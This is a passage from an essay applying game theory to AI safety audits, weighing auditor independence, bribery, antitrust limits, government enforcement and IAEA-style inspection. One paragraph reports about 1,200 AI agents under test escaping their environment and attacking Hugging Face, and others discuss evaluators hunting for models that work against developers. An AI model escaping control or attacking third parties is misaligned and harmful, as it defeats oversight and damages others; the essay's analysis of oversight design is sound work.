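Three of the Accord's four layers look for problems. If each caught a rushing developer 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, together they would catch one 49 percent of the time. At the running example's penalty of 8, the expected penalty would be 3.9, nearly twice the gain of 2 from rushing. If all three layers relied on the same internal records and missed the same things, the expected penalty would be 1.6, less than the gain, and both developers would rush.

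The Accord sets no penalty, so its expected penalty is zero however good the auditors are. Any deterrence must come from elsewhere, such as customers, directors or the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents. An auditor's report could become evidence in a case like that, but the penalty would then depend on whether the report leaves the company.

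Nobody has measured the detection probability either. In the best-known of the incidents, in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total, and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

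More time would not remove all the uncertainty. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). So a modeller should not assume that a diligent auditor has a high p.

A fixed-enforcer model supports more days on site, wider access and a real penalty. It gives no guidance on the table's first three rows, because in the model p doesn't depend on who picks the auditor.

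### An auditor that wants to be invited back

If the auditor is a player, it may hide a bad report even when nobody has offered it a bribe. In the bribery version of the running example, hiding a report lowers the auditor's expected payoff by 5. Suppose that the developer always renews the contract after a clean report but only half the time after a bad one, and that a renewal is worth 12 to the auditor. An honest bad report then lowers its expected payoff by 6, so it does better by staying silent.

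Refusing payment weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because evaluators also value access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but the two plan to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much the assessment team can see. An evaluator whose work requires unreleased models cannot easily replace a developer that shuts it out.

Future employment and ownership have similar effects. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists equity stakes, bonuses linked to a developer's performance and later jobs at the developer among the threats to independence. It also cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, reportedly turned down a chance to be bought by OpenAI for more than 5 billion dollars, according to the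 blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The reported price gives an idea of how much a developer might legally be able to offer an evaluator's owners.

Control over publication matters as much as pay. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October, weeks after both had endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, saying that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. A new evaluator therefore has to earn its editorial independence from the company it is evaluating, which gives it a reason to be agreeable at first.

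OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, which will have six people inside the company for four months, show how much depends on the details of the agreement. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo can talk to.

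That last rule limits what the auditor can learn from the people most likely to know. Three safety researchers objected that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The company had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. Thezvi adds that the dismissals might discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, and that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still considers the evaluators credible and the work worth doing.

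These evaluators also have reasons to be honest. Their influence depends on outsiders believing them, so a reputation for leniency would hurt them as it would hurt Dixit's intermediary. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If readers treat a refusal as bad news, refusing harms the developer. The evaluator does not have to accuse anyone, and it loses less goodwill than it would by reporting a violation.

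Precautions against leaks can make evaluators less independent. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having their own employees observe evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also limit an evaluator to one client at a time, whose contract it couldn't afford to lose.

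### One auditor for everybody

Developers could instead share an auditor. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in which every participating developer pauses if one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same "mutual auditor" and promises to pause certain work if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that a competitor's model has failed.

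In the two-developer game, a mutual auditor gives a developer a reason not to hide its model's failure. Suppose a developer learns that its model has failed and that its rival is pressing ahead. It gets 0 if it pauses alone and 2 if it hides the failure and continues. Under the mutual auditor, both pause and each gets 4. But once both have paused, each could gain 2 by secretly starting again, so the auditor has to monitor the pause as well as the test.

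Under the scheme, a bad report about one developer's model interrupts the work of all the auditor's clients, so all of them may prefer an auditor who rarely finds anything. A developer that is far behind, however, may be tempted to fail its own test, because that would also stop the leader's work.

American antitrust law is a further obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the gains. Felstead applied this to four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

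- If each developer pauses on its own initiative, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the developers sign a joint contract to pause, the risk is considerable.
- With a mutual auditor, there is no joint contract, but a failure by one company suppresses the output of the others, so a court may still see a coordinated restriction.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

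Felstead thinks the developers could argue that a mutual auditor should get the gentler legal test if it is independent and its own tests are objective and leave it no discretion. An auditor would therefore have the best chance of lenient legal treatment if it behaved like an exogenous enforcer. Such an auditor is also harder to bribe because it has less to decide. However, developers can train their models to pass a fixed test, and an auditor without discretion may have to approve a model it has good reason to distrust.

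Officials have so far shown little interest in an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, who compared regulation combined with an antitrust exemption to "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the Accord's dates. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats. That policy covers technical warnings and does not necessarily protect an agreement about the pace of development.

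Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a proposal by Senators Banks and Schiff for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The exemption would help an auditor warn other developers of a danger, but a joint pause would still carry the risk described in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, that a court could treat the pause as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

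### A licence to lose

The nonprofit Fathom promotes a voluntary scheme similar to Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets. A developer that opts in gets partial protection from liability if a government-licensed organisation certifies it. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl objects that such organisations would behave like the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies and took their business to a more compliant one if an analyst hesitated. The agencies had government approval too, but the penalties for bad ratings came a decade later and never threatened their survival.

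Delay alone greatly weakens a sanction. If a monitor discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a loss of 20 in ten years is equivalent to a loss of 7.7 today. With a one in four chance of discovery, the monitor's expected sanction for hiding a report falls from 5 to 1.9, and the reward needed to prevent bribery at a penalty of 8 rises from 3 to 6.1.

The protection from liability also weakens deterrence directly. If certification halves what a rushing developer stands to lose, from 8 to 4, the required detection probability doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The scheme could still be worthwhile if certified audits more than double the chance of catching a rusher. That depends on the quality of the auditors, which Scholl doubts.

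Anthropic's own draft bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and would change. Politico published the confidential bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

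In a fixed-enforcer model, the missing licence changes nothing, while the court test lowers the chance that a finding leads to a penalty. If evaluators find 60 percent of serious problems and a court agrees in a third of those cases, the government blocks a model in 20 percent of cases with serious problems, which is too few to deter rushing when the penalty is 8. If evaluators are players, a licence matters because they can lose it. An unlicensed evaluator that overlooks a violation may damage its reputation, but nobody can bar it from the next audit.

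The bill's approach still has a reasonable case. Licensing takes time and could keep out small research groups when few organisations can do the work, and a requirement to persuade a court protects careful developers from arbitrary orders. But both choices reduce deterrence to some extent. If the bill also overrode state laws like those California uses against developers, it would remove one of the few penalties that an auditor's findings can now trigger.

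The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, and draft rules would spell out what access it can demand. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the draft's inclusion of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the systems that host a model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Deeper access should raise the detection probability. Legally required access should also make the evaluator more independent, because the developer cannot threaten to withdraw it.

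### When the government is a player

Leicht argues that the American government should back outside evaluators and secure their access to the companies, both to investigate incidents and to maintain a permanent presence. He thinks the government lacks the expertise to do this itself, that evaluators are not tied to any one agency in the contest over AI policy, and that placing government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. The evaluators would investigate and report, and the government would decide what to do.

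This changes two answers in the table, since the government would decide whether an evaluator comes in and would receive its findings. Leicht accepts that evaluators may grow too close to their hosts, but thinks this is a bigger problem while evaluation is voluntary. He expects an official mandate to make evaluators more adversarial. In the example of the auditor who wants a renewal, a mandate would remove the loss of 6 from an honest unfavorable report, so the auditor would again prefer honesty unless somebody bribed it.

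But the government then becomes the player whose incentives decide the outcome, and its behaviour in 2026 was hard to predict. On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier version allowed 90 days, and that Trump delayed signing because he feared losing ground to China. The final order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

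Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. In early November, the administration was still declining to release information about the framework behind the tests, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

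A fixed-enforcer model based on the June order would have set the penalty at zero. The government turned out to have a heavy penalty and to be willing to use it, which is evidence against the view that official threats to AI developers are empty. It is weaker evidence that the threats deter rushing, because a developer that does not know the rules cannot be sure that being careful will protect it.

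Suppose that the government penalises a rusher with probability 0.5 and a careful developer, by mistake or because the developer misread a secret standard, with probability 0.3. Care then lowers the chance of a penalty by only 0.2. With a penalty of 8, care reduces the expected loss by 1.6, which is less than the gain of 2 from rushing, so both developers rush. Doubling the penalty to 16 makes care the better choice, but a careful developer then loses 4.8 on average. That is more than the 4 it earns when both are careful, and both would have been better off without an enforcer.

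If the rules were clear enough to cut the rate of mistakes to 0.1, the original penalty of 8 would be more than enough to deter rushing. A government has good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them. It can still publish the standard, the appeals procedure and the number of models it has held back.

Leicht admits that his scheme would begin with phone calls from the White House, because he doubts that Congress will legislate in time. He expects the companies to cooperate because OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their planned stock market listings by suing. That may be true now, but it makes the penalty depend on a temporary circumstance. Once the shares are trading, a developer might be more willing to sue, and a later administration might not make the calls.

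A government that wants to beat a foreign rival may also lose by acting on an evaluator's truthful report. If the government loses more by delaying an American model for a month than it gains by enforcing the rule, better evaluators will not make it enforce. Laws can make inaction harder, for instance by requiring the government to explain in writing why it ignored a finding. Leicht calls oversight of the evaluators an open problem, and oversight of the officials they report to is one too.

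### Inspectors who depend on the inspected

An agreement between states needs inspectors whom no single government controls. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure declared material, seal containers, review camera footage and send samples to laboratories. A model can reasonably treat the probability of detection in this routine work as fixed, because several people can recheck a seal or a sample.

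The rest of the system consists of players. Member states fund the agency, and the United States pays about a quarter of its regular budget. If inspectors report a violation, a board of 35 member states votes on whether to find the state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a penalty. In 2011, the board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to refer Syria over a suspected secret reactor, but the Council took no action.

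The chance that a violator is punished is the chance that inspectors detect the violation multiplied by the chance that members then act. If the penalty is 8 and the gain from cheating is 2, inspectors who catch nine in ten violators would deter cheating only if members punished at least 28 percent of those caught. Inspectors who catch one in four would need members to punish every time.

To find secret sites, the agency depends on information from others. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities while a weapons programme went on elsewhere. In North Korea, the inspectors' own samples did not match what the country had declared, but American satellite photographs also helped show the board that there were hidden waste sites. North Korea refused an inspection of those sites in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States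 with good intelligence choose what to share, so the probability of detecting an undeclared site may depend on whose ally built it.

Proposals for an international body to oversee AI differ in how well they explain why anyone would enforce the rules. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's leaders, suggests that the world may eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. This is an exogenous enforcer, because the proposal lists powers without giving anyone a reason to use them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager and colleagues, proposes a body that would certify that a country regulates its own developers properly. Other countries would refuse products from places without a certificate.

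Trade restrictions involve more players in enforcement, and the international body does not have to enter any laboratory. But the inspectors then depend on national regulators to be diligent, and those regulators may want their own companies to win. Importers would also have to give up useful products, so the threat would be strongest against countries whose AI systems others can easily replace and weakest against the leaders of the race.

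The United States and China could each veto any Security Council penalty for breaking an agreement between them. The realistic punishment would be the one in Gan's game, in which the betrayed state restarts its own programme. The role of an international inspectorate would then be to inform both sides, and each would have to believe its reports without trusting the other side. Staff from both countries could inspect together, as in Aarne and Petrie's chip factories, but each government would have to let rivals near its most valuable technology. If a state could catch up in six months, a board would also have little time to meet, argue and vote.

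### What each safeguard costs

The most direct way to limit a developer's power over its auditor is to remove its control over the auditor's pay. Koivula and Tlaie propose doing this through a pooled AI Assessment Fund. If developers contribute to the pool regardless of what the auditors find, an honest report no longer threatens the auditor's income. If contributions are voluntary, each developer has an incentive to leave them to the others, so somebody has to make them compulsory. The fund's managers then decide which auditors get work, and if the developers elect those managers, the developers can still collectively favour lenient auditors. The managers should also decide on dismissals, which would make it harder for a developer to get rid of a strict auditor but also slower to replace a bad one.

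Random assignment, which was part of the reform in Gujarat, would stop auditors from courting particular clients, but AI has too few auditors for it. Leicht describes METR as the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator, with Apollo Research approaching that and others covering narrower areas. Six companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December. If each evaluator could work at only one company at a time, a lottery would need at least six evaluators that can do the same job. Until then, a fund could assign smaller tasks by lottery, such as repeating one test on a stored copy of a model, and leave long embedded assessments to specialists.

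Those repeated tests would also help to deter bribery. Suppose a second team re-examines one audit in five and always finds what the first team hid. If the largest bribe a developer would pay is 8, the sanction for hiding must be 40 for the average penalty to match the bribe. Re-examining half of all audits would lower the required sanction to 16. The second team needs the same confidential access as the first, so each extra check adds to the risk of leaks. Developers also have to preserve the models and records that the first team saw.

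Vigilant incentives, which are payments an auditor forfeits if it misses a violation, suit risks that appear quickly. For risks that take years to appear, the payer would have to withhold the money until then, and small nonprofits cannot wait that long to be paid. Nonprofits that refuse payment altogether can forfeit only their reputation and any licence they hold.

Insurance can also raise an inspector's loss from a missed violation, which reduces rushing in the inspection game. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a boiler exploded in a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected boilers and insured them. An inspector that also insures pays for the accidents it fails to prevent. This method stops working for a catastrophe larger than the insurer's assets, because the insurer can't lose more than it has.

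Several monitors are harder to bribe than one, but they may leave the work to one another, as in the earlier example with two monitors. OpenAI avoids this problem by giving its assessors different jobs. Apollo looks for models that work against their developers' intentions, METR studies one large training run, Transluce reviews OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire examines the inner workings of models. Each is clearly responsible for its part, but no assessor checks another's findings. A designer who wants both clear responsibility and resistance to bribery needs some overlap, perhaps on the questions where a wrong answer would be most dangerous.

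Published records let outsiders hold a monitor to the inspections it has promised. Full publication could reveal trade secrets, help attackers, or show developers where the monitor does not look. Much of the benefit comes from less sensitive facts, such as how many inspections took place, which requests the developer refused, how long it took to answer, and how much it redacted. Transluce's promise to publish refusals does not expose OpenAI's trade secrets, and the Accord's signatories could all accept the same rule.

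Rules about jobs and disclosure address rewards that evaluators might receive later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Transluce has published an independence policy and will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. A cool-off period stops a developer from immediately rewarding a lenient evaluator with a job, but it also makes evaluation a less attractive career for the few people who can do it, many of whom could earn far more at a developer.

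Separating the body that finds violations from the one that punishes them makes extortion harder, because an evaluator who cannot impose a penalty has less to threaten a developer with. Developers may also show more to an evaluator that cannot shut them down. However, findings can fail to lead to a penalty, as happened when the Syrian case reached the Security Council. The Accord runs this risk within a single company, because the board committee that hears the auditor also answers to shareholders who may want the model released.

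A designer can narrow that gap by fixing the response in advance. For example, a serious finding confirmed by two evaluators could delay a release by 30 days unless a court lifts the delay. The delay would start automatically, so nobody could quietly decide against punishing the developer. But mistaken findings would also delay safe models, and developers would have a stronger reason to dispute every finding before it became official. The length of the delay also has to match the stakes. Thirty days may be enough to stop a developer from releasing a flawed product, but would matter little to one that can keep using the model internally.
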